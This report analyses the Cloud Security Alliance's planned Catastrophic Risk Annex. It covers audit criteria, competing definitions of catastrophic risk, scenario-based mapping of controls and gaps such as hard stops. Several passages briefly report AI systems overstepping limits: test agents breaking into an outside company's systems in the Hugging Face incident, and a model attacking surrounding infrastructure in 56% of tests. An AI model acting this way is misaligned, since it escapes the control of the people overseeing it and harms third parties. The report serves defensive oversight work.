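# Testable controls for catastrophic AI risk in production: defining evidence requirements and independent assessment criteria

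## Controls, audits and the plan for a Catastrophic Risk Annex

Companies that run AI systems use safeguards such as input and output filters, limits on the tools a system may use, human approval for certain actions, and shutoff switches. For ordinary security risks, such as leaked data or stolen passwords, outside assessors have long checked such safeguards so that customers need not rely on a supplier's word. In 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security standards for cloud computing, set out to do the same for catastrophic harm from AI. Its project, the Catastrophic Risk Annex, is due to finish in December 2027 and should give assessors a set of safeguards to check and a way to decide whether each one works. The vocabulary for this comes from auditing.

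### The vocabulary of an audit

A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a specified harm. For example, a bank may guard against theft or error by a single employee with a rule that two people must approve any payment above £100,000. The rule and the software that enforces it together form a control. A catalogue of controls for banks would probably state the control objective, such as "no employee can send a large payment alone", rather than the rule itself, and leave each bank to decide how to meet it.

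An assessor cannot judge a bank against a sentence this vague, because it doesn't define "large". The assessor needs a criterion, which is a condition that the bank either meets or does not. For example, the payment system must refuse every transfer above £100,000 that lacks approval from two different people. The assessor also needs an evidence requirement, which specifies what evidence the bank must provide, in what form and how recent it must be. It might include the system's current settings, a complete list of the past year's large transfers with the names of those who approved them, and a live attempt to make a large transfer with only one approval.

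A control can fail in its design or in its operation. It lacks design effectiveness if it would miss its objective even when everything worked as described. This would happen if the software counted approvals by user account and some managers had two accounts, or if a clerk could split £150,000 into two payments of £75,000. A control lacks operating effectiveness if it did not work as described over a stated period. For example, the bank might have closed both loopholes, but staff might still have sent forty large payments on one signature each during a system failure in August. An assessor can judge the design from rules, settings and a few trials. To judge the operation, the assessor needs records from the whole period, not just a successful trial on one afternoon in November.

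An outside assessor can report the result as a certificate or an attestation. In certification, a certification body checks an organisation against a published standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate for a fixed term. The body should itself be accredited, meaning that an authority has formally recognised it as competent and impartial. The relevant international standards are ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. Both cover an organisation's management system, which is the set of policies, duties and reviews it runs on. In attestation, an auditor gives an opinion on particular controls in a report. The usual format is SOC 2, which American accountants developed, and its "Type II" version covers how the controls operated over a period. A certificate would assure the bank's customers that the bank has an orderly way of choosing and reviewing its controls.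 They could learn from a Type II report, for example, that the auditor sampled sixty payments and found one with only a single approval.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is a catalogue of control objectives for AI systems, which the Annex will extend. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) presented the first version in July 2025, with 243 objectives in 18 domains. The Alliance developed it from its older catalogue for cloud services. Some domains, such as identity and access management, would be familiar to any security auditor, while others are specific to AI, such as model security, which covers risks like model theft and poisoning. Each objective is labelled with the type of control, the company responsible, the technology layer, the stage of the system's life, and the threats it addresses.

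Version 1.1 of the AICM, which the Alliance released in June 2026, has 247 objectives. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the accompanying material: a questionnaire of 320 questions, guidelines for implementing and auditing the controls, and tables that compare the AICM with other frameworks. By Bregkou's count, 85 of the 247 objectives have no counterpart in the EU's AI Act, 110 have none in the risk frameworks of NIST, the American standards institute, and only 5 have none in ISO/IEC 42001. These counts show only what the other frameworks lack relative to the AICM, whereas developing the Annex requires identifying what the AICM itself lacks. In 2025, Catteddu promised mappings in the reverse direction, from other frameworks to the AICM.

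An AI service usually involves several companies, and the catalogue assigns work to each. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, a trade-press report on the release, lists five roles. The model provider trains and supplies the model, the cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure, and the application provider builds the product that people use. An "orchestrated service provider", which combines AI components and services, may sit between them. The AI customer is the organisation at the end of the chain.

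The Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines differ by role even where the objective is worded identically. Objective A&A-01 requires an organisation to have audit policies and keep them up to date. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has the auditor confirm that the provider has version-controlled policies for checking its models, and that these cover retraining and automated updates. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* has the auditor check whether procurement policies and contracts state what audits the vendors must undergo. For companies between the two, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* adds the risks that arise when components from several suppliers interact. A single verdict on "the AI system" would therefore have to draw on audits of several organisations, each of which sees only its own part.

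### STAR for AI and its levels

Assessments against the AICM feed into STAR for AI, an assurance programme that the Cloud Security Alliance launched in October 2025 and modelled on its older STAR programme for cloud services. At Level 1, a company answers the questionnaire about itself and can have an automated tool, Valid-AI-ted, score the answers. Level 2 requires third-party assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* describes a public registry that shows each company's level, badges and submitted documents.

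The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened Level 2 in November 2025, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a company then needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a score from Valid-AI-ted. The accredited third party had certified the management system, but the evidence for the AICM's own controls was the company's answers and an automated score of them. In the bank's case, that would mean a certificate for good risk management and the bank's own statement that two people sign.

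The programme had widened by November 2026, when a company could reach Level 2 through ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or a SOC 2 report, in each case with a scored questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now describes the AICM controls on the ISO/IEC 42001 route as "implemented and assessed", a stronger claim than the original design supported. The Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor who certified the company, rather than the company itself, to submit the certificate. Attestation follows a separate procedure.

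### What the Annex is meant to do

The Cloud Security Alliance announced the project on 29 April in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026). The project is meant to identify the AICM controls that bear most on catastrophic risk, write new ones where there are critical gaps, and define evidence requirements and testing criteria that an independent assessor could use. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Alliance set up for AI security and safety, runs the project. Its stated focus is on what assessors can test in production, meaning the live system with its real users, data and tools.

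The Alliance offered four examples of such tests. An assessor might verify that nothing can bypass a human approval step. This applies the bank's two-person rule to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, code or a payment interface. The assessor might also test whether action gating, which holds back a class of an agent's actions until a rule or a person permits them, prevents "unsafe escalation". The operator might be asked to demonstrate that kill switches and rollback work "under pressure". A kill switch, or hard stop, is a mechanism outside the AI system that halts it and withdraws its access, while rollback undoes changes by restoring an earlier state. Finally, the assessor might check whether telemetry, the measurements that a running system sends to its operators, reveals emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody designed or expected.

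These subjects are well chosen, but none is yet specific enough to be a criterion. "Under pressure" might mean heavy traffic, a partial power failure or an agent resisting shutdown. Until the phrase is defined, two competent assessors could watch the same kill switch work and reach opposite verdicts.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds long-term work on AI safety, is funding the project. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) acknowledges the support but does not give an amount. A group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is to develop the controls. Membership is open to qualified experts and to members of the CSAI Foundation's Executive Advisory Committee, according to the Alliance's web page for the project, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*. Catteddu, the Alliance's chief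 technology officer, leads the project with John Yeoh, its chief scientific officer.

### Timetable and status

The Alliance has described the schedule three times, each time differently. The April announcement had four dated phases. At the end of July, the project page had a looser calendar. On 5 August, three months after the first launch, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the initiative's launch again in a press release that listed three phases and no dates.

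| Step | April 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group | no mention | convened in June 2026 | "will convene" |
| Writing the controls | June–September 2026 | 2026–2027 | no date |
| Writing the test protocols | October–December 2026 | no separate step | no separate step |
| Pilot assessments | January–June 2027 | 2027 | no date |
| Training of assessors | January–June 2027 | no mention | no mention |
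| Registry entries and closing report | July–December 2027 | no mention | no mention |
| Completion | December 2027 | December 2027 | no date |

Some of the differences may just be loose drafting. The July page describes the expert group as "convened and at work", and a press release that refers to the same group in the future tense a few days later may have reused older text. The missing steps matter more. In April the Alliance set aside three months for validation protocols, which were to cover resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), the enforcement of limits on tools, and the reliability of rollback and containment. The later versions include "stress-testing" the controls and pilot audits, but no longer set aside time for writing the tests. The Alliance may have folded that work into the drafting of the controls. If it has dropped the work, pilot auditors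 will have to devise their own tests, and their results will be hard to compare.

Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) noted at the launch that the announcement contained no specific control text. Web and news searches for anything published since August 2026 find no control text or test protocol for the Annex, though search indexes can lag by months and may have missed a recent draft. Some draft control texts date from March 2026, before the launch, and are covered in the later discussion of gaps. In late November the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* web page listed the project as "Advancing", and none of the three newest publications shown there was part of the Annex. The control language is overdue under the April timetable, which also has the test protocols due this month, but nothing is late under the July timetable, in which drafting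 runs into 2027.

### The case against existing controls

The Alliance is adding an annex to the AICM's 247 existing objectives because, it says, older risk frameworks did not anticipate systems that act on their own, use tools and operate at scale across critical infrastructure. Many existing controls are therefore, in its words, too abstract to validate, too static to capture behaviour at runtime, and too narrow to address systemic failures. The April announcement contained no examples of such controls, but the AICM's own audit guidelines allow a first check of the claim.

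The controls vary in how concretely they can be audited. The objective AIS-11 reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." Few subjects bear more directly on catastrophic risk, but the objective doesn't specify where the boundaries should lie. The guidelines for model providers help a little. They have the auditor find out whether the model can act as an agent, inspect its refusals and output filters, and read the documentation of its limits, but they don't define what would count as a failure. The procedure for AIS-04, on secure development, is more concrete. The auditor obtains a complete inventory of the models developed or changed during the audit period, checks it against training logs and deployment pipelines, draws a sample, and confirms that each model in it went through adversarial testing before release, much as an auditor would check the bank's payments. Objectives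 are supposed to be abstract, so the missing criteria deserve more of the criticism than the objectives do.

The criticism that controls are too static is stronger, though it is easy to overstate. Much of the catalogue runs on an annual cycle of policy reviews and independent assessments, and an agent can do a great deal of damage between two reviews. But AIS-09, which covers checking what users feed into a model, already comes with guidelines on regular red-teaming (attacks by testers who play the adversary) and continuous monitoring. The weakness is that these guidelines have the auditor confirm that the provider attacks its own model and acts on what it finds, but don't require the auditor to attack anything. The Annex's example tests would go further by requiring someone to try to get past the approval step while an assessor watches.

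It is harder to judge whether the catalogue is too narrow. The nine threat categories that Catteddu listed in 2025 include data poisoning, model theft, denial of service and "loss of governance/compliance", but none is catastrophic harm as such. Yet a control can be relevant to catastrophic risk without being labelled that way. A limit on what an agent may do surely would be, and the Annex's first task presupposes that some existing controls are. A firmer answer needs a definition of catastrophe, and the Alliance has so far only sketched one, as consequences that are large-scale, irreversible and society-wide. Its two examples, loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour, are possible causes of harm, and neither establishes how much harm must follow before the Annex applies.

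## Which risks and which deployments count as catastrophic

The Alliance's sketch of catastrophe has no numbers. Other texts do have them, and they range from 50 people to 100,000.

### Four definitions

California set the lowest threshold in SB 53, its 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law's text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft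 if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, so the figure of 50 probably came more from negotiation than from calculation.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, starts from a list of risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an AI evaluation group, draws mainly on the Code and lists four risks that a developer must always analyse: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The last of these has no counterpart in SB 53. The developer must add other risks if they stem from the model's advanced capabilities, could have a significant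 impact at scale, or could spread at scale along the value chain. The template sets no threshold for deaths or financial loss.

OpenAI works with two definitions at once. Its document for regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adopts the EU's four categories and California's figures, though it shortens the latter to 50 "fatalities". An explosion that killed ten people and maimed sixty would pass the statutory line but not that one. For its own decisions the company uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the bar for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk from it meets five conditions:

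- someone can describe a causal path to severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe in the sense just given;
- the outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with existing tools and without frontier AI;
- the harm is immediate or beyond remedy.

The latest published version of that framework is Version 2, from April 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "extends beyond" it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the framework's categories in November.

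The Alliance's own draft of March 2026, on its lab site, has four categories of risk and a threshold of 100,000 people affected.

| Text | Threshold | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evasion of control |
| EU Code, as METR renders it | No number | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation; others by criteria |
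| Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| March 2026 draft | 100,000 people affected | Four categories |

How strict the draft's threshold is depends on what "affected" covers, even though its number looks like the highest. A two-hour power cut can affect 100,000 people without killing anyone, while a chemical release that killed 3,000 people and affected no one else would fall below the threshold. A criterion would have to specify which harms count toward the number, such as death, serious injury, or loss of water or power for more than a stated number of days.

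### Outcome, capability and access

An assessor also needs a rule for which systems to examine. The rule can depend on the outcomes a system could cause, its model's capabilities, or what the deployment lets it access and do without human involvement.

SB 53's definition and the draft's threshold are both based on outcomes. This is the most direct approach, since the outcome is what everyone wants to prevent, but nobody can determine it by examining a live system. Applying either test requires a forecast, and a company that wants to stay out of scope has an incentive to underestimate the harm. A definition that lists qualifying causes, as SB 53's does, also excludes harm from any other cause.

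OpenAI's framework sets risk levels by capability. A model rates High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It rates Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the first model at the Critical level, after the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

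An advantage of such tests is that the provider can run them before anyone deploys the model, but the results don't account for where the model will be used. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and makes slides and spreadsheets, as High in biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*. By November 2026 both GPT-6.2 models were rated High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). An Annex with only this trigger would cover every expense-report assistant built on these models but miss a weak model that controls a dam. SB 53 uses a cruder proxy to define which developers it covers, training with more than 10^26 computing operations, and California's Department of Technology must review that definition every year from 2027.

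Access and autonomy are easier to check, because the assessor can inspect the system's permissions and approval rules. METR lists relevant "affordances" such as tool use, lack of oversight, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. But a chatbot with no tools can still help someone make a weapon. A system can also gain access that nobody gave it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a cybersecurity test for OpenAI broke into the systems of an outside company that no list of their permissions would have included.

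It would make sense for either capability or access to bring a deployment into scope, and to define the purpose of the controls by the outcome they should prevent. Requiring both would exclude a weak model with access to a dam's controls. Accepting either makes the scope wide, which is tolerable if each deployment needs only the controls that match its reason for inclusion. A capable model would need safeguards against weapons misuse, and a system with dangerous access would need limits on its actions.

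### How the draft qualifies a risk

In the March draft, a panel of at least seven experts makes the forecast by rating a proposed risk's likelihood and severity over three rounds. The risk qualifies if the median rating is at least "Possible" for likelihood and at least "Severe" for severity. Repeated rounds are characteristic of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War for questions with little data. In a typical Delphi study, the experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This gives them a chance to correct a mistaken assumption without deferring to the most senior panelist.

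With seven experts, the median is the fourth-highest rating, so a risk qualifies if at least four experts choose "Possible" or higher and at least four choose "Severe" or higher. These need not be the same four, so a risk can qualify even if only one expert believes it is both possible and severe. The median also ignores how far outliers lie from the middle. This prevents one alarmist or industry loyalist from skewing the result, but it also discards the view of a member who alone knows of a specific way to cause the disaster. Taking the median of each expert's combined judgement of likelihood and severity would fix the first problem, and the panel could address the second by publishing dissenting reasons with the result.

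A more basic objection is that the experts have no frequency data. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every day, but there is no series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. "Possible" might mean one in twenty to one expert and one in ten thousand to another, so after three rounds they could agree on the word while their probability estimates still differ.

The ratings are used only to decide which risks to include, not as probabilities, so the objection is not fatal. Including a risk that never materialises wastes some auditors' time, but leaving out a real one means that nobody checks the safeguards against it. A low bar such as "Possible" is therefore reasonable. The experts also have more evidence than the objection implies, because data often exist for individual steps in a scenario. For example, after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI tested whether models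 would attack surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These rates are evidence about one step towards a catastrophe, though neither is the probability of one.

The panel would still need to know whether it is rating one deployment or every copy in use. Experts may well answer differently depending on which they consider, and three invented cases show how much this matters.

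### An agent on the power grid

Suppose a utility lets an AI agent adjust generation and open circuit breakers in a region of two million people. In January, the agent misreads a faulty sensor and cuts the power for three days.

The case easily passes the draft's threshold and clearly meets the access trigger. The other definitions cover it surprisingly poorly. California's SB 53 would probably not count it as a catastrophic risk. More than 50 people might die, but an accidental error is not a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime on the law's list, and an agent that stays within its permissions has not evaded anyone's control. The harm might not reach the thousands of people that OpenAI's framework requires, and it would hardly be "net new", since faults in ordinary software can already black out a region.

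Most of the important controls belong to the deployer, in this case the utility. It decides which breakers the agent can open, how large a change needs an operator's approval, and how staff run the grid by hand after a hard stop. The model provider has to give notice before it changes the model, and say what it has and hasn't tested the model for. The provider may not know that its model runs a grid. SB 53's duties fall on developers, so they don't apply to a utility that only buys a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies under the law at about five to eight.

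### A chemistry agent with a laboratory

A research agent that plans syntheses, orders reagents and operates laboratory equipment is the easiest case to classify. California's list and the EU's both include help with a chemical weapon, and the agent's capability and access would both bring it into scope. A model meets one of OpenAI's Critical thresholds if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole production cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention, but that threshold doesn't mention chemical threats, although the category covers both biological and chemical threats.

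Testing has begun to cover this kind of system. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation by Sequitur Research of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do alone. In a simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results. An assessor can learn about the model from this evaluation, but not what a particular laboratory's robots will accept.

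In this deployment, the model provider and the laboratory each control safeguards that the other cannot. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A laboratory could not have fixed the model, and probably would not have noticed the problem while the filters were working. The laboratory decides who may use the agent, which substances the agent can order, and which syntheses require a chemist's signature. If a provider relaxes its filters for trusted researchers, more of the protection depends on those decisions, and an assessor would have to examine both companies' controls together.

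### A million office agents

A model provider might sell thousands of companies an agent that reads email, edits files and makes small payments, and together those companies might run a million identical copies. If each copy caused a loss of just over $1,000, the total would exceed $1 billion, and if one copy in ten harmed one person, 100,000 people would be harmed. An assessor who considered each deployment separately would still rule them all out of scope, because the worst one copy can do is perhaps empty a company's account, which is far below all the thresholds.

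Whether a million copies of an AI system pose a catastrophic risk depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each copy makes a serious error on one day in 10,000. If the errors are independent, about 100 copies will fail each day, and 100,000 will never fail on the same day in practice. If the errors all share one cause, every copy will fail on the same one day in 10,000. The chance of such a day in a given year is 1 − 0.9999^365, or about 3.6%. An assessor who tested a single copy would measure the same failure rate in both cases.

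A single cause can make many copies of a model fail together, such as a faulty update or a malicious instruction on a website that many of them read. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The copies also have identical safeguards, so an input that gets past one copy's filter gets past all of them.

SB 53 counts harm from "a single incident" but doesn't define an incident, so it is unclear whether a bad update would count as one incident or many. The capability trigger would cover the agent if its model were rated High in biology, but that rating concerns a different risk, and training the model to refuse questions about pathogens wouldn't reduce the risk from a bad update. METR's wording comes closest to addressing the problem because it includes the number of users and spread along the value chain.

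The Annex could treat all copies that share a model version, an update channel or a source of instructions as one deployment. The worst-case loss is then roughly the number of copies affected, times the loss per copy per hour, times the hours until someone stops them. A million copies that each lose $200 an hour for six hours lose $1.2 billion. If the provider sends each update to 1% of the copies first and notices the fault within those six hours, the loss is $12 million. If the deployers instead cap each copy's payments at $50 an hour, the loss is $300 million.

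The responsibilities follow from the same calculation. The provider controls how fast an update spreads and how quickly it can halt every copy, while each deployer sets its own payment limit. Releasing updates in stages doesn't protect against the malicious website, because it reaches old and new versions alike, so only the payment limits and the hard stop can limit the harm in that case. A company with 200 copies can't do the calculation because it doesn't know how many others exist. The provider would have to disclose that number to the assessor.

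## Matching existing controls to scenarios and finding the gaps

Once a deployment is in scope, someone has to decide which of the AICM's 247 objectives matter for it. It is safer to start from the catastrophe and work back to the controls, although searching the catalogue for words such as "agent", "oversight" and "incident" is the quickest method. A keyword search finds controls on the right subject, but many of them could fail without making a catastrophe more likely, and the only control that prevents it may have a title that doesn't suggest its importance.

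### From scenario to controls

The assessor writes the scenario as a chain of events, all of which must happen for the harm to follow, and lists at each link the controls that could break the chain there. The assessor then imagines that each control in turn fails while everything else stays the same, and keeps the control only if the outcome becomes more likely:

importance of a control = P(outcome if the control fails) − P(outcome if the control works)

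Reliability engineers call this difference Birnbaum importance and use it to find the components a system depends on most. The Cloud Security Alliance planned a catalogue of high-risk scenarios for the Annex's drafting phase, so there should be scenarios to apply this measure to.

For the power-grid agent, the chain has five links:

1. A faulty sensor reports that a line is dangerously overloaded.
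2. The agent believes the reading and decides to open breakers.
3. The commands reach the breakers.
4. Nobody halts the agent before the region is dark.
5. Operators take three days to restore power.

Some invented figures show how the test works. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading twice a year, and the agent acts on one such reading in ten. Nothing blocks the agent's commands, staff fail to halt it in time in half the cases, and one in five of the resulting blackouts lasts three days. The expected rate of three-day blackouts is 2 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. Now suppose an operator must approve any command to open more than two breakers, and operators wrongly approve one bad command in twenty. The rate falls to 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. If the approval step failed, the rate would rise by 0.019 a year, so the step stays on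 the list.

In the AICM's terms, the utility is an AI customer. The table applies the test to ten objectives, whose wording and guidance come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026).

| Objective | Link | If it failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input Validation (AIS-09) | 2 | The agent would act on more false readings | Keep |
| Agent Access Restriction (IAM-18) | 3 | The agent could operate breakers it has no need for | Keep |
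| Human supervision (GRC-15) | 3 | Commands would go through without approval | Keep |
| Security Monitoring and Alerting (LOG-03); Audit Logs Monitoring and Response (LOG-05) | 4 | Staff would notice the problem later | Keep |
| Unique Identities (IAM-12) | 4 | Staff might be unable to cut off the agent alone | Keep |
| Business continuity policy (BCR-01) | 5 | Restoring power would take longer | Keep |
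| AI Sandboxing (AIS-13) | None | No change, since the agent's job is to operate the breakers | Drop |
| Network Security (I&S-03) | None | No change, since the sensor and the agent both have authorised connections | Drop |
| Clock Synchronization (LOG-06) | None | Investigators would struggle to reconstruct events afterwards | Drop |

Sandboxing fails the test in this scenario because AIS-13 isolates an AI system's tools to prevent "unintended interactions with critical systems", and this agent is meant to interact with the power grid. Network security fails for a similar reason, though it would matter a great deal if an attacker forged the sensor reading. These results hold for one chain only, and the Annex should leave out a control only if it fails the test in every scenario.

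Unique identities matter because staff may have to halt the agent by revoking its account. If the agent shares that account with other control software, revoking it would stop the other software too. Unique identities don't break a link by themselves, so an assessor who looked only for direct effects would miss their value.

Two of the retained controls fit the scenario less well than their titles suggest. The AIS-09 guidance for AI customers focuses on checking the provider's input validation. A model provider can filter malicious prompts, but only the utility can compare a sensor reading with three neighbouring sensors that show a normal load. The GRC-15 guidance for customers calls for human supervision of outputs that affect user rights, financial outcomes or legal exposure. Its examples are healthcare, hiring, credit and law enforcement, and none involves physical equipment. The guidance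 for all companies calls for human approval of "high-impact" decisions, but the utility has to decide whether opening a breaker is one.

The test can also mislead when two controls guard the same link. Suppose the utility has an interlock, a simple device that prevents more than four breakers from opening in ten minutes. If the interlock never failed, the approval step could fail without changing the outcome, and the assessor would discard it. The assessor would likewise discard the interlock if the operators never made a mistake. The assessor therefore has to repeat the test on each control with the other switched off, and then test both failing at once.

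Controls at the same link often fail together. If the operator's screen shows the same false reading that misled the agent, the operator will probably approve the command. Chemical engineers, who analyse accidents in much the same way, count a safeguard as a separate layer of protection only if it doesn't depend on the fault that started the accident or on another safeguard. By that rule, the approval step counts only if the operator can see a second, independent measurement. Without one, the figure of one wrong approval in twenty is far too low.

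A mapping should also name the version of the catalogue. *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a listing of an earlier version by the community project Open Security Architecture, gives Output Validation as AIS-09 and Agent Access Restriction as IAM-19. An assessor who took the numbers from one version and the text from the other would examine the wrong controls.

### What other catalogues would add

NIST's SP 800-53, the American government's main catalogue of security and privacy controls, covers the middle of the chain somewhat better than the AICM does. Its dual authorisation control requires two people to approve actions that the organisation selects. Its "Safe Mode" control has a system restrict its own operation when it detects certain conditions, and its fail-safe procedures control sets out what must happen after particular failures. Together these could break links 3 and 4. But each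 control leaves the organisation to decide details, such as which actions need two people and which conditions trigger the safe mode, and a utility could choose badly.

An overlay would help fill in the values that the catalogue leaves blank. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay adapts the catalogue to a type of system by selecting and modifying controls, adding guidance and setting those values. NIST plans five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems.

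NIST intended to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. On 20 October 2026, after that fiscal year had ended, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications, and both agent overlays were still proposals. The October update renamed the project because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST discusses working drafts in a Slack group, so the public page may understate its progress. Even a finished overlay might not suit the grid, because the project focuses on the confidentiality, integrity and availability "of information and users", and the harm here comes from a loss of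 electricity.

Open Security Architecture estimates SP 800-53's average coverage of the AICM's objectives at 74.4%. It rates coverage as full for 37 of the 243 objectives, substantial for 161, partial for 43 and weak for 2. These ratings are expert judgements of how similar the content is, and they don't measure how much of the risk SP 800-53 would remove. For example, Open Security Architecture matches the SP 800-53 control on access enforcement to the AICM objective on hardening models against adversarial attack. Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers but doesn't make the model more resistant to their attacks.

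ISO/IEC 42001 is an even clearer example of the problem. By Bregkou's count, it has a counterpart for nearly every AICM objective, yet it would add the least to the grid's protection. Under its annex of 38 reference controls, the utility would assess impacts, monitor the system, keep event logs and divide responsibilities with its suppliers. It could do all of this conscientiously and still let the agent open forty breakers without approval, as long as it had considered and accepted the risk.

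AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, applies to a particular deployment rather than to the whole organisation. Virtualization Review reported that version 1.1 of the AICM comes with a mapping to AIUC-1. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the standard's six domains, of which Society comes closest to covering catastrophic risk. It requires guardrails against cyber exploitation, misuse of the system and threats to national security. These guardrails would be valuable for the chemistry agent, where the danger is a person with bad intentions. They wouldn't stop any step in the grid scenario, because nobody misuses the agent there.

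Other parts of AIUC-1 come closer. The Reliability domain includes tests for unauthorised tool calls and for hallucinations. The tool-call tests would pass the grid agent's command, which is authorised but mistaken. The hallucination tests might catch an agent that invents a sensor reading, but probably not one that relies on an incorrect reading the sensor actually produced. The Accountability domain requires plans for AI failures, which could shorten the blackout. Sigman, a manager at an audit firm, also describes technical tests of how the system performs in production, which are closer to the Annex's aims than anything in ISO/IEC 42001.

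The interlock may well be the best control in the chain, and it would work the same way if a human sent the commands. An Annex that gave credit only for AI controls would push utilities towards more elaborate filters when a cheap device at the breaker would be more effective.

### Four kinds of gap

A gap is a link in a credible scenario for which the catalogue has no adequate control for an assessor to check. The AICM has four kinds of gaps, which need different fixes.

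Some scenarios appear to have no matching control. None of the 243 objectives in version 1.0.3 has a title that mentions a hard stop, an agent that modifies itself, or an agent that creates other agents. This is strong evidence of a gap, but not proof, because a title doesn't always reveal what an objective contains and version 1.1 has four more objectives. The objective most likely to cover a hard stop is GRC-15, on human supervision. Its guidelines cover approvals, overrides, interventions and escalation, but they don't mention a way to halt the system without its cooperation.

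A control can also exist but be too vague to assess. LOG-05 requires "appropriate and timely actions" when monitoring detects an anomaly. An hour may be timely for a leaked password, but the grid agent could open every breaker it controls in that time. If staff took forty minutes to respond, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the utility had met the objective. AIS-11, the single sentence on security boundaries for agents, is also too vague. The Cloud Security Alliance gives implementers more detail than it gives auditors. It advises implementers to set each agent's limits by role, data sensitivity and environment, try to break through those limits, and, where appropriate, plant decoys that reveal an agent straying outside them.

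Other controls cover only a point in time. I&S-03 requires a review of network configurations at least once a year, and A&A-02 requires an independent assessment just as often. An agent that makes a decision every ten seconds makes about 3.15 million decisions between annual reviews. The guidelines narrow this gap by adding an assessment after "significant changes", but the company decides which changes are significant, and a utility may not know that its provider has changed the model.

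The hardest gap to close is when a control covers one organisation but the failure affects several. Suppose two neighbouring utilities use agents built on the same model, and each plans to import power from the other in an emergency. Both utilities pass their assessments. The provider then releases an update that makes the model treat a missing sensor reading as an overload. Both agents open breakers on the same evening, and neither utility has power to send to the other.

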